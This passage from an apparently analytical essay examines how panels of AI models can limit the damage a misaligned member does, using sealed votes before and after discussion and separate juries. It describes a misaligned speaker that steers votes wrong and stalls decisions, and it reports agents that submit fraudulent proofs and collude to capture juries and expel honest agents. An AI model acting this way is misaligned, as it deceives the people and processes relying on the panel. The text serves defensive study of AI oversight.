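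An operator can keep some of the benefit of discussion by holding a sealed vote before it and a second vote after it, and acting only if both give the same result. The panel then makes a wrong decision only when both votes are wrong, so it makes no more wrong decisions than either vote alone would.

Suppose honest discussion corrects some wrong votes and raises competence from 0.7 to 0.75, while a misaligned speaker turns some right votes wrong and lowers it to 0.6. The table shows the percentage of cases that the panel of nine decides correctly, decides incorrectly or leaves undecided.

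| Votes that count | All honest: right / wrong / undecided | One misaligned speaker: right / wrong / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 90.1 / 9.9 / 0 | 80.6 / 19.4 / 0 |
| After discussion | 95.1 / 4.9 / 0 | 59.4 / 40.6 / 0 |
| Both must agree | 90.1 / 4.9 / 5.0 | 59.4 / 19.4 / 21.2 |

If the operator has to choose one vote, the vote after discussion is more accurate on average as long as the chance of a misaligned speaker is below about 19%. But that average is a poor guide if the speaker saves its arguments for the few cases that matter. Requiring the votes before and after discussion to agree halves the honest panel's wrong decisions, and a misaligned speaker can then add only the wrong decisions that its own vote causes. However, the speaker can now leave a fifth of cases undecided. Those cases are easy to pick out for review because the discussion reversed the result.

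Members should probably see their own sealed vote and reasons when they vote again. In Laustsen and colleagues' tests, Llama 70B's score for persuading Qwen 72B was 0.13 when Qwen could see its earlier answer and 0.76 when it could not. When Llama 70B was the model being persuaded, the score was 0.53 either way, so an operator would have to test each model.

Members could also share less, either by exchanging evidence but not verdicts or by discussing a case for only one round. This makes most sense when members have different evidence, since otherwise they have little to learn from one another. A group may also get some of the benefit of discussion without holding one. *DarkForest* (2026) reports a method in which models answer independently and a coordinator examines how they agree and how uncertain they are. On MMLU-Pro, the method was right 58.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for a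 majority vote on the same answers and 56.4% for a vote weighted by reliability. The members can't persuade one another, but the coordinator makes the final decision, so a misaligned coordinator would be worse than a misaligned member.

### Separate juries

The operator can also separate the models that argue from those that vote. In the worked example, giving the misaligned model's vote to an honest model raises accuracy from 59.4% to 73.3%, even if all nine voters still read the misaligned model's argument. If the voters see only the evidence, accuracy returns to 90.1%, so most of the benefit comes from keeping the argument away from them. The model judge in Hu and colleagues' experiment read all five reports along with the posts, so it lacked this protection.

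A Google DeepMind paper from December 2026, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, tested juries of AI agents against coalitions of agents. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries*, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures and could report one another's fraudulent proofs. When the agents had no means of governing themselves, 44% to 50% of their proofs were fraudulent. When they could govern themselves, they retracted every fraudulent proof in the tests, expelled every offender and punished no honest agent.

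That changed when dishonest agents coordinated. A coalition of about half the agents could take over juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. Juries independent of the group and juries of designated "police" agents resisted better. These results come from a large coalition, so they provide little evidence about what one misaligned agent could do.

The size of a dishonest coalition may matter so much because it determines how often a randomly drawn jury has a dishonest majority. If 20 of 100 agents are dishonest, a jury of nine has a dishonest majority about 1.5% of the time, compared with half the time if 50 are dishonest. Each honest agent that such a jury expels also increases the coalition's expected share of the next jury. Drawing jurors from outside the group breaks this cycle, provided the outsiders are not more copies of the misaligned model.
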